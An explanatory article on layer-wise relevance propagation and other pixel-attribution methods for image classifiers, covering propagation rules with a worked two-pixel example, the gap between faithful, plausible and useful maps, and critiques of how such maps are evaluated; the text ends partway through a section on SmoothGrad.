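# Layer-wise relevance propagation and pixel attribution: how the maps are made, how they are scored, and whether they help people understand a model

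## What does a map of relevant pixels claim to show?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "rooster" or "table lamp". LRP takes the classifier's score for one class and divides it among the pixels, giving each pixel a number for its part in the result. Shown in colour, these numbers form a relevance map. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. LRP is one of many attribution methods, which give each input feature (here, each pixel) a number for its part in one prediction. Much of the demand for these methods exists because a classifier can be accurate for bad reasons, for instance because the photographs it learned from had some accidental regularity.

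### The network and its class score

Most of the classifiers in question are neural networks. A network consists of simple units, or neurons, in layers. The first layer holds the pixel values. Each neuron in a later layer takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before it (their activations), multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function *g*:

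$$x_j = g\Big(\sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of neuron *i* in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron *j*, and $b_j$ is the bias. A common choice for *g* is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $g(t) = \max(0, t)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights of 3 and −4, and no bias. If the input activations are 2 and 1, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2 and the neuron outputs 2. If they are both 2, the sum is 6 − 8 = −2 and the neuron outputs 0. Training adjusts the weights, over many labelled pictures, until the last layer's outputs match the labels.

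The last layer has one neuron for each class, and its output is the class score, or logit. The softmax then converts the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to one. For their first network for handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues computed the maps from the score and left out the softmax. This choice affects what the map explains, because the probability of "wolf" can go up when the score for "husky" goes down, even if the score for "wolf" stays the same.

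That digit network was small. It had 784 inputs (one per pixel of a 28-by-28 image), two layers of 400 neurons each and ten outputs, with about 478,000 weights in total. A person could inspect every weight and still not learn why the network classified a particular scrawl as a 7.

LRP is meant to fill this gap. In the notation of Bach and colleagues, the method looks for numbers $R_d$, one for each pixel *d*, that approximately add up to the output $f(x)$ for picture *x*:

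$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d$$

A positive pixel score $R_d$ is evidence that the class is present, and a negative one is evidence against it. A propagation rule, applied from the last layer back to the first, determines how much each neuron passes down to its inputs. For display, each $R_d$ is divided by the largest absolute value in the picture and then given a colour. In one colour scheme, positive values are red and yellow, negative values are blue, and values near zero are green. The colour therefore shows a pixel's score relative to the largest in the same picture, not how high the score was. The paper warns that this scaling can amplify noise when the class is absent, and suggests scaling over a whole set of pictures instead.

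A class score depends on the entire picture, including its background and blank parts, so a relevance map of that score is not an outline of the object and may have to assign relevance to empty areas. In the digit experiments, for example, much of the positive relevance for a "4" falls on the empty space at the top of the figure, because a stroke there would close the loop and make a 9. Similarly, sky can count towards "airplane".

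It can also be unclear which question a map answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from the coarser "Why dog?". Fur texture may separate two breeds of dog but not help explain why the picture shows a dog rather than a cat. According to the paper, the field has never agreed on what such maps are for, and viewers who do not know which question a map addresses are liable to misread it. LRP in its basic form maps a single class score, so it addresses "Why husky?".

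### The promise of 2015

The abstract of the 2015 paper claims that an expert can use the maps to check "intuitively" whether the classifier decided correctly and to pick out regions for closer study. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) makes the same claim with a picture of a rooster. The relevance lies on the bird's red comb and wattle, which, according to the caption, lets one verify that the system works as intended.

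The 2015 paper has no experiment with people to test whether experts can do so. The researchers drew maps for four kinds of images and interpreted the maps themselves. The first kind was synthetic pictures of polygons and circles, where positive relevance gathered around the polygons, as it should for a classifier of polygons. The others were photographs of buses, people, airplanes and cats from a standard collection (PASCAL VOC 2009), the handwritten digits, and photographs run through a ready-made network for 1,000 classes. The only quantitative check, called pixel flipping, was done on the digits. It inverted the pixels with the highest relevance and recorded how fast the prediction collapsed, which measures the network's behaviour and involves no viewers. The paper's discussion acknowledges that it was not clear how to judge a map "beyond simple visual assessment" and offers pixel flipping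 as a start.

Bach and colleagues' own examples show a weakness in judging maps by eye. In their map for a tabby cat, relevance falls on the fur and also on the road under the animal. The network may well respond to both, since, as they point out, the road has a similar colour and texture to fur. But they also concede that relevance might reach a dead end in the lower layers and be distributed at random, in which case the patch on the road would be a product of the method. Nobody can tell which explanation is right by looking at the map. When two photographs of toilet paper gave unconvincing maps, Bach and colleagues blamed the classifier, whose scores for the class were low. Visual inspection will rarely count against the method if sensible maps are taken as evidence for it and senseless ones are blamed on the classifier.

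Leaving people out of the evaluation was common, and it still is. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI of every kind, not only relevance maps. Of these, 253 had terms in their title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 (0.7% of the total) had carried one out. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search would miss studies described in other terms. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. However, they cite an earlier survey in which Nauta and colleagues examined 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five evaluated with users. The error may therefore be larger than tenfold, at least for papers at those venues, though one in five is still a minority.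 Some of the 128 studies were also of little use, since 13 did not report how many people took part and many asked little more than whether participants found the output explainable.

Applied papers still tend to show just a few example maps. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a paper on telling generated pictures from photographs, finds that papers in its area typically print a handful as illustration. With so few maps, a reader cannot tell whether a map is informative or would highlight the same part of the frame in any picture.

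### Faithful, plausible, useful

"A good map" can mean at least three things. The first two, faithfulness and plausibility, have had settled names since Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers kept confusing them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For a relevance map, this means whether the pixels with high relevance are the ones the output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) apply the distinction to images in *EvalAttAI*, noting that a map with its important pixels inside the object of interest is plausible but may still misrepresent what the network used.

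The third property is usefulness, how much a map improves a person's measured performance at some task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, chose as their task the prediction of the model's output, an ability that goes by the name of simulatability. Participants first study *K* pictures together with the model's outputs, one group with maps and another without. Then both groups see new pictures, with no maps, and guess what the model will output. The measure is a ratio:

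$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied without them}}$$

If people correctly predict the model's output 60% of the time without maps and 75% of the time after studying them, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio of 1 means the maps made no difference. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model mislabels the picture.

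An example shows how the three properties differ. Suppose somebody trains a network to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stand on snow and the huskies on grass. (Colin and colleagues ran an experiment with participants on a classifier of this type.) The network's "wolf" score ends up depending on the snow and hardly at all on the animal. For a photograph of a wolf in winter, a map with its relevance on the snow is faithful, because it is correct about the network, but implausible, because most people would not accept snow as evidence of a wolf. A map with its relevance on the muzzle and ears is plausible but unfaithful. It looks just like the rooster's comb example, and a viewer who applied the 2015 promise to it would see no problem with the network.

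This does not determine whether either map is useful. Suppose viewers are asked to predict the network's output for a husky on snow. A viewer who understands the first map will correctly answer "wolf". Another may notice a bright area near the animal's feet, conclude that the network relies on the paws, and wrongly answer "husky". The second map will also mislead viewers about this photograph. But its viewers will do very well if the test pictures are mostly wolves on snow and huskies on grass, because the animal and the background in those pictures suggest the same answer. A map's usefulness therefore depends on the task, the test pictures and the audience.

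Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented case from text classification to argue that an improvement in users' performance is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement of an explanation is not evidence of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need one.

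*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely instead on indirect measures that make different assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg identify one such assumption behind highlights and heat-maps, without endorsing it: some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently. They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and a critic can always find an input on which it fails.

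### From a good score to an informed person

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". They sort evaluations by how much of that human remains:

- *Real users on real tasks.* Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and the researcher counts errors. For comparison, the authors want to know how well explanations by other people would have helped. This is the most direct evidence and the most expensive.
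- *People on simplified tasks.* Lay participants choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or name the change to an input that would alter the output. Such studies cost less and allow more participants.
- *No people.* A formal quantity stands in for the quality of the explanation, and a computer evaluates it.

The third kind of evaluation uses a proxy score. For relevance maps, one proxy is how the class score falls as pixels are deleted in order of relevance. Another is whether the map changes when the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers, and a third is how much relevance lies inside a region that somebody has marked as correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated what the proxy measures, while a method is still immature, or where experiments on people would be unethical. They say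 it is an open problem which proxies to trust for which real tasks.

Proxy scores are cheap, and Colin and colleagues describe the ones for faithfulness as the primary means of evaluating attribution methods. To get from a high score on one of these to the expert of 2015, who looks at the map and knows whether to accept the decision, takes three premises:

1. The proxy score measures faithfulness.
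2. A faithful map carries the information that a person needs for the task.
3. People extract that information from the map.

Samek and colleagues come close to stating the first claim when they call the average drop in the prediction under perturbation "an objective measure of explanation quality". Researchers usually assume the second without stating it. The word "intuitively" in the 2015 abstract implies the third.

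Each premise can fail while the other two hold, as the wolf classifier shows. The first fails if covering part of a photograph with grey squares lowers the "wolf" score only because the network wasn't trained on images with grey squares. A map would then score well wherever its relevance was. The second fails if the relevance is correctly on the snow, but the viewer needs to know whether whiteness or texture made the difference, for example to predict the output for a wolf on white sand. The map gives a number for each pixel but doesn't show which property mattered. The third fails when a viewer has all the necessary information but misreads it, like the viewer who saw paws. If any of the three premises is false, the maps might still help people, as the punctuation marks did in Jacovi and Goldberg's story, but the score would no longer be a reason to think so.

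## How does layer-wise relevance propagation compute its map?

LRP takes the class score as the relevance of the output neuron and uses a propagation rule to pass it down to the pixels. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so it is quick even for large classifiers. Choosing the rule is the difficult part. Different rules give different maps of the same prediction, and a pixel that counts for the class under one rule can count against it under another.

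### Messages and conservation

Bach and colleagues describe the backward pass in terms of messages. A message $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the amount of relevance that neuron *j* passes down to neuron *i*, one of its inputs. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages that reach it from above, and the messages it passes down must add up to that same relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j} \qquad\qquad \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j$$

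If both conditions hold everywhere, the total is the same in every layer, from the class score down to the pixels. This requirement is conservation:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_d R_d$$

The 2015 paper defines LRP by these conditions and not by a formula, so any procedure that meets them counts as LRP. Bach and colleagues point out themselves that the conditions guarantee neither a unique map nor a meaningful one. Their counterexample is a linear classifier, whose score is a bias plus a separate term for each of its *V* inputs:

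$$f(x) = b + \sum_d \alpha_d\, \phi_d(x_d)$$

Here $\phi_d$ is some function of input *d* alone and $\alpha_d$ is its weight. The natural choice is to give each input its own term and an equal share of the bias, $R_d = b/V + \alpha_d \phi_d(x_d)$. But another formula also conserves relevance:

$$R_d = f(x)\, \frac{|\alpha_d \phi_d(x_d)|}{\sum_{d'} |\alpha_{d'} \phi_{d'}(x_{d'})|}$$

Suppose there is no bias and the two terms are 6 and −2, so the score is 4. The first formula gives the map (6, −2) and the second gives (3, 1). Both maps add up to 4, but the second formula counts the input that lowered the score as evidence for the class. That formula always gives every input relevance of the same sign as the score, which Bach and colleagues consider unrealistic for many classification problems.

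In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) give even cruder examples. One map spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and another puts the whole score on the first pixel, whatever the picture. Both satisfy conservation exactly. They conclude that nobody can list every property a meaningful map should have, and that the choice of algorithm has to determine the rest. Samek, Arras and colleagues acknowledge in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that there is no agreed list of axioms.

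### The basic rule on a network with two pixels

A sensible rule should take account of both the weight on a connection and the activation that passes along it. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) gives the reason: a feature seems relevant if the classifier reacts to it and the feature is actually present in the picture. The weight alone shows only the reaction. LRP therefore works with the contribution $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, the amount that neuron *i* added to the sum inside neuron *j*. That sum, including the bias, is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

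$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

A network with two pixels and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. It has no biases, and the pixel values are $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) = 1 \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + 2x_2) = 4 \qquad f = 3h_1 + h_2 = 7$$

The second pixel has a mixed role, since it holds back $h_1$ and drives $h_2$.

The output neuron starts with a relevance of 7. It received 3 from $h_1$ and 4 from $h_2$, so these are their relevances. The first pixel contributed 2 to $h_1$ and the second contributed −1, for a sum of 1. The message from $h_1$ to the first pixel is 2/1 × 3 = 6, and the message to the second is −1/1 × 3 = −3. Both pixels contributed 2 of the 4 in $h_2$, so each gets 2. Adding the messages gives 6 + 2 = 8 for the first pixel and −3 + 2 = −1 for the second. The map is (8, −1), which sums to 7. The first pixel's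 relevance can exceed 7 because the second pixel's is negative.

Real networks have biases, and LRP-0 assigns them a share of the relevance. If a neuron's inputs contribute 3 and its bias contributes 1, a quarter of the neuron's relevance goes to the bias and never reaches a pixel. Conservation then holds only approximately, unless the user redistributes the bias's share among the inputs.

### LRP-0 is gradient times input

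The gradient of the class score has one entry per pixel, which measures how fast the score changes with that pixel's value. A simple attribution method called gradient times input makes its map by multiplying each entry by the pixel's value. In networks made of linear, ReLU and max-pooling layers, LRP-0 produces exactly the same map.

The proof goes down the network one layer at a time. Suppose that the relevance of every neuron in some layer equals its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation, $R_j = x_j\, \partial f / \partial x_j$. This is true of the last hidden layer, where the score is a weighted sum and LRP-0 gives each neuron its own term. An active ReLU neuron outputs its sum unchanged, so $x_j = z_j$, and the denominator of the rule cancels:

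$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\; z_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The sums include only active neurons, because an inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on and its slope is zero. A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of its inputs. LRP passes all of the neuron's relevance to that input, and the gradient also flows only to that input. The argument fails for a curved activation function such as the hyperbolic tangent, because the ratio of a neuron's output to its summed input no longer equals the slope.

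In the two-pixel network both hidden neurons are active. Near this input the network therefore reduces to

$$f = 3(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + 2x_2) = 4x_1 - x_2$$

The gradient is (4, −1), and multiplying by the pixel values (2, 1) gives (8, −1) again.

According to *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022), Shrikumar and colleagues were the first to note the equivalence, in 2016. It seems at odds with the original paper, which presented LRP as different from methods based on partial derivatives and called derivatives at the input "not useful" for its aim. But Bach and colleagues were arguing against the gradient alone, without the multiplication, and LRP can also handle functions that have no derivative. Still, for the most common type of image classifier, ordinary gradient software could already compute everything their simplest rule gives.

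LRP-0 therefore shares the gradient's main defect. In a deep ReLU network, the gradient can differ greatly between two nearly identical pictures even when their scores are almost the same, a problem called gradient shattering. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, report that LRP-0 works well on shallow networks but gives overly complex, hard-to-use maps on deeper ones. The other rules depart from the gradient largely to get steadier maps.

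### Rules that depart from the gradient

**Epsilon.** LRP-0 divides by $z_j$, which can be close to zero when large contributions cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives 100 from one input and −99.9 from another, the sum is 0.1 and the messages are 1,000 and −999. They add up to 1, as conservation demands, but they would swamp everything else in the map. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant:

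$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With ε = 0.9, the messages shrink to 100 and −99.9, and nine tenths of the neuron's relevance disappears. A neuron loses the largest share of its relevance when its contributions are weak or cancel. In the lower layer of the two-pixel network, an ε of 1, which is far larger than normal, removes half the relevance of $h_1$, whose inputs conflict, but only a fifth of the relevance of $h_2$. The map becomes (4.6, 0.1), which sums to 4.7 instead of 7.

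**Alpha-beta.** Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, so that they cannot cancel in a denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their sums, each including the bias if it has that sign. The user decides how much weight negative evidence gets. A common setting is α = 2 and β = −1. At $h_1$ this gives messages of 6 and −3, the same as LRP-0. But $h_2$ has no negative contributions, so its second fraction is 0/0. If we treat this as zero, $h_2$ passes down 4 to each pixel, a total of 8 from a relevance of 4. The map is then (10, 1), which sums to 11. Requiring α + β = 1 therefore guarantees conservation only at neurons with contributions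 of both signs, or where β is zero.

**Z-plus.** Setting α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative contributions altogether. Where activations are never negative, as they are after a ReLU, this is the z-plus rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

Only the first pixel contributes positively to $h_1$, so it receives all 3 units of $h_1$'s relevance. The messages from $h_2$ are still 2 and 2, so the map is (5, 2). If the class score is positive, this rule never produces a negative value. Using it in every layer also produces a map that changes little when a different class is being explained, a problem that a later section discusses.

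**Gamma.** A later rule, from 2019, lies between LRP-0 and z-plus. It increases positive weights by a factor that the user chooses and leaves negative weights alone:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i \,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j$$

At γ = 0 this rule is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches z-plus. With γ = 1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ still have relevances of 3 and 4, because the output neuron's weights are both positive. The weights into $h_1$ change from 1 and −1 to 2 and −1, so the contributions become 4 and −1. These sum to 3, the relevance of $h_1$, so the messages are also 4 and −1. Both weights into $h_2$ double, so its relevance still splits into 2 and 2. Adding the messages to each input gives the map (6, 1).

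The second pixel had a relevance of −1 under LRP-0, and now it has +1. For any γ, its relevance is

$$R_2 = 2 - \frac{3}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

which is zero at γ = 0.25. Below that value a coloured map shows the pixel in blue, and above it in red. Neither the network nor the picture has changed. Near this input the score is still $4x_1 - x_2$, so making the second pixel slightly brighter lowers it. A viewer who takes red to mean "more of this would raise the score" will be wrong about this pixel whenever γ is above 0.25. A user of the gamma rule could reply that it answers another question, about what built up the activations, and that the second pixel did help to build up $h_2$. That is a fair reply, but it means that nobody can interpret the sign of a pixel without knowing the rule and its settings.

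**Bounded pixels.** The input layer needs separate treatment, because zero means different things for activations and for pixels. A ReLU activation of zero means that the neuron detected nothing. A pixel value of zero may be black, or mid-grey if somebody has shifted the brightness scale, and either can be evidence. Under LRP-0 or z-plus such a pixel always has zero relevance. Montavon and colleagues' rule for this layer uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, $l_i \le 0$ and $u_i \ge 0$:

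$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left( x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - u_{i'} w_{i'j}^- \right)}\, R_j$$

Each pixel now gets credit for its distance from the least favourable value it could have had. If pixel values run from 0 to 2, the first pixel's term for $h_1$ is 2. The second pixel's term is −1 + 2 = 1, because it lowers $h_1$ by 1 but could have lowered it by 2. The messages from $h_1$ are therefore 2 and 1, those from $h_2$ are again 2 and 2, and the map is (4, 3). If pixel values ran from 0 to 3, the map would be (3.5, 3.5), the uniform map that Montavon and colleagues used to show that conservation guarantees little.

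### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues had found these first rules largely by trial and intuition. Later in 2015, Montavon and colleagues wrote that the choice among them "lacked a strong theoretical justification", and they proposed deep Taylor decomposition to provide one. It starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slopes at some nearby point $\tilde{x}$:

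$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

If $\tilde{x}$ is a root point, where the function is zero, the first term vanishes and each remaining term can serve as a pixel's relevance. The root point serves as a reference: the picture without the thing to be explained. In Montavon and colleagues' illustration, the classifier detects buildings and the root point is the input photograph with the building blurred. The two pictures differ only at the building, so only its pixels receive relevance.

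Expanding a whole deep network around a root point works badly. The search for a root point is slow and may fail. It can also end at a picture that looks identical to the original, since imperceptible changes can alter a network's output. A single expansion also relies on the network's gradient, which is noisy. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one neuron at a time. They write the relevance of a neuron as a function of the activations below it, find a root point of that small function, and use the terms of the expansion as messages.

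In the two-pixel network, the relevance of $h_1$ is $3h_1 = 3\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. Moving away from the input (2, 1), this first becomes zero on the line where the two pixels are equal. Taking the slopes from the side on which the neuron is active, a root point (*r*, *r*) on this line gives messages of 3(2 − *r*) to the first pixel and 3(*r* − 1) to the second. They add up to 3 for any *r*. The rules turn out to be different choices of *r*:

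| Rule in the lower layer | Root point for $h_1$ | Messages from $h_1$ | Complete map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 6, −3 | (8, −1) |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | (1/3, 1/3) | 5, −2 | (7, 0) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (2/3, 2/3) | 4, −1 | (6, 1) |
| Z-plus | (1, 1) | 3, 0 | (5, 2) |
| Bounded pixels, range 0 to 2 | (4/3, 4/3) | 2, 1 | (4, 3) |

The root closest to the input in ordinary distance is (1.5, 1.5), which differs from all of these. Montavon and colleagues use the closest root to derive another rule, for inputs that can take any value. This rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and gives the map (2.3, 4.7), where the second pixel receives twice as much relevance as the first.

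Montavon and colleagues use the range of permitted values to choose the root point. ReLU activations cannot be negative, which leads to the z-plus rule, and pixels have a lower and an upper limit, which leads to the bounded rule. However, the range alone does not decide between the five root points in the table, because they all lie between 0 and 2. Montavon and colleagues also want a map to be "consistent", meaning that it conserves relevance and has no negative values. As they note, this amounts to assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence. The two-pixel network does contain contradictory evidence, and LRP-0 fails the requirement because its map shows that evidence.

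Five of the six people who wrote the original LRP paper also wrote this one. A few months earlier, they had objected to a map because all its values had the same sign. Samek, Arras and colleagues return to that earlier view and list meaningful signs among the properties a faithful explanation should have.

The experiments in the deep Taylor paper do not settle the matter. In one, a network with 400 hidden neurons had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. A Taylor expansion of the whole network lost much of the relevance between the output and the pixels, whereas deep Taylor decomposition conserved all of it and produced no negative values. A map that spread the score evenly over the picture would also have passed both checks. For large networks, the paper relies on a few photographs in which the relevance falls on features such as a shark's dorsal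 fin or a motorbike's wheels.

### The objection from Sixt and Landgraf

Advocates of LRP have cited deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust the maps. Sixt and Landgraf examined the theory in 2022 and found that it does not justify that trust. Their argument depends on whether the root points change when the input changes slightly.

Suppose first that they stay fixed. Then the expansions, applied one after another through the layers, collapse into a single formula:

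$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

Here ∇*f* is the gradient and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. With the root at zero, this is gradient times input, which still relies on the noisy gradient that the theory was supposed to improve on.

If the root points move with the input, as they do under z-plus, the relevance of the layer below depends on how fast they move. The theory places no limit on this speed, so whoever designs the rule can obtain any map by choosing how the root points respond to the input. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a theory that can justify anything is not sufficient.

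Sixt and Landgraf also question whether the expansions are valid. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions, each with its own gradient. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer cannot enlarge this region, and they note that nothing in the propagation rules keeps the root points inside it. They tested the rules by computing root points for 1,000 random inputs to a random, untrained network with three layers of ten neurons each. If the root points were valid, the gradient at each would match the gradient at its input, but every rule produced some mismatches. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, the gradients matched for only 38.7% of the root points, and even a match does not prove that the point is in the right region.

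The test was meant to refute a general guarantee, and an untrained toy network is enough for that. The result does not show how large the errors are in a trained classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect the errors to be worse in bigger networks because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

The derivation needs another approximation for deep networks. In the two-pixel network, the relevance of $h_1$ is exactly 3 times its activation. With more layers above, the factor that replaces the 3 also depends on the activations, but the derivation treats it as constant. Montavon and colleagues argue that this dependence is weak. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the factor can be constant only within one linear region, and that the root points often lie outside that region.

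A rule may work well even if its derivation fails, so none of this shows that a particular map is wrong. But the derivation is no longer an independent reason to believe the map, and any support for a rule has to come from testing its results.

### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network. By 2019 many practitioners were combining several, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues set out to measure whether this helped. Image classifiers of the time usually began with convolutional layers, in which each neuron receives input from a small patch of the layer below, and ended with fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives input from the whole layer below. The usual combination was as follows:

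- LRP-0, or epsilon with a very small ε, in the fully connected layers near the output.
- Alpha-beta, with α = 1 or 2, in the convolutional layers.
- The bounded-pixel rule or the flat rule at the input. The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs, whatever their weights or values.

The rules offset each other's weaknesses. LRP-0 separates one class from another but becomes noisy when it runs through many layers, so the combination uses it only in the top few. Alpha-beta gives smooth maps but loses the distinction between classes, which matters less once LRP-0 has separated them in the upper layers. The flat rule blurs the finest detail, and extending it to more of the lower layers coarsens the map from patches of fur to the general area of the cat. This combination goes beyond the 2015 theory, whose version for ready-made deep networks requires z-plus in every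 layer except the first.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the combination on two collections of photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. From PASCAL VOC 2007 they took about 10,000 pictures, many with objects of several classes, which gave some 15,000 pairs of a picture and a class. They explained these with a network called CaffeNet. From ImageNet they took the 50,000 validation pictures and explained them with VGG-16, a deeper network with 138 million weights. The main score μ is the share of all positive relevance that falls inside the box. Because a large box captures a lot of relevance by chance, they also computed a weighted score:

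$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{total}}} \qquad\qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{\text{area of picture}}{\text{area of box}}$$

The results were averages over each collection, with higher values being better:

| Rule | VOC, μ | VOC, μ_w | ImageNet, μ | ImageNet, μ_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination with α = 2 and flat rule at the input | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |
| Combination with α = 1, no flat rule | 0.539 | 2.664 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
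| LRP-0 in every layer | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
| Alpha-beta with α = 1 in every layer | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |
| Relevance spread evenly over the picture | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 |

On PASCAL VOC, both combinations clearly outperform the single rules. LRP-0 does better there, relative to the other rules, than on ImageNet, which is consistent with the idea that it works less well in deeper networks. The ImageNet results only partly support the paper's claim that the combination "clearly outperforms other methods consistently". The combination with α = 1 puts slightly less relevance inside the box than plain alpha-beta (0.690 against 0.699) and does better only on the weighted score, which favours small objects. One version of the combination did best on both weighted scores, but the advantage depends on the version, the network and the scoring method.

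The test also assumes that the classifier relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this assumption by covering either the box or everything outside it with average colours. Covering the box reduced the class score more sharply, especially when the object was small. This is reasonable evidence that the two networks relied mainly on objects on average. It does not show how much of the relevance in any one picture should lie in the box, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues say that both collections contain some misleading backgrounds.

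According to this study, the case for the combination had previously rested on human observation alone. People had tried various rules and kept those whose maps looked better. A 2019 overview by several of LRP's inventors, quoted by Sixt and Landgraf, advised users to inspect the properties of the layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". That is sound advice for making maps readable, but it selects for maps that look plausible. If users choose a rule because its maps fall on the expected objects, they learn little about the classifier when the next map does the same. The box test replaces the viewer's impression with a number, but that number still depends on a human judgement of where the evidence ought to be. For the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow, the box test would give a low score to a rule that put the relevance on the snow and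 a high score to one that put it on the wolf.

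## How do other pixel-attribution methods differ, and can they all be right?

LRP starts with the class score and divides it among the pixels. Other attribution methods measure how fast the score changes with each pixel, or they alter the picture and run the classifier again. The two-pixel network from the LRP examples is small enough to compare them by hand. Its class score is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\ x_1 + 2x_2)$$

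which equals 7 for the picture (2, 1). Setting only the second pixel to zero raises the score to 8, setting only the first to zero lowers it to 2, and with both at zero the score is 0.

### Methods that follow slopes

The simplest map is the gradient, $R_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$, which measures how fast the score would change if pixel $i$ changed very slightly. For the two-pixel network it is (4, −1), so brightening the second pixel by 0.1 lowers the score from 7 to 6.9. These slopes need not add up to the score, but gradient times input, (8, −1), does add up to 7 here. Each of its values is the score the pixel would account for if its slope stayed the same as the pixel was reduced to zero.

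SmoothGrad averages the gradient over *N* copies of the picture, each with its own random noise $\varepsilon_n$:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon_n)$$

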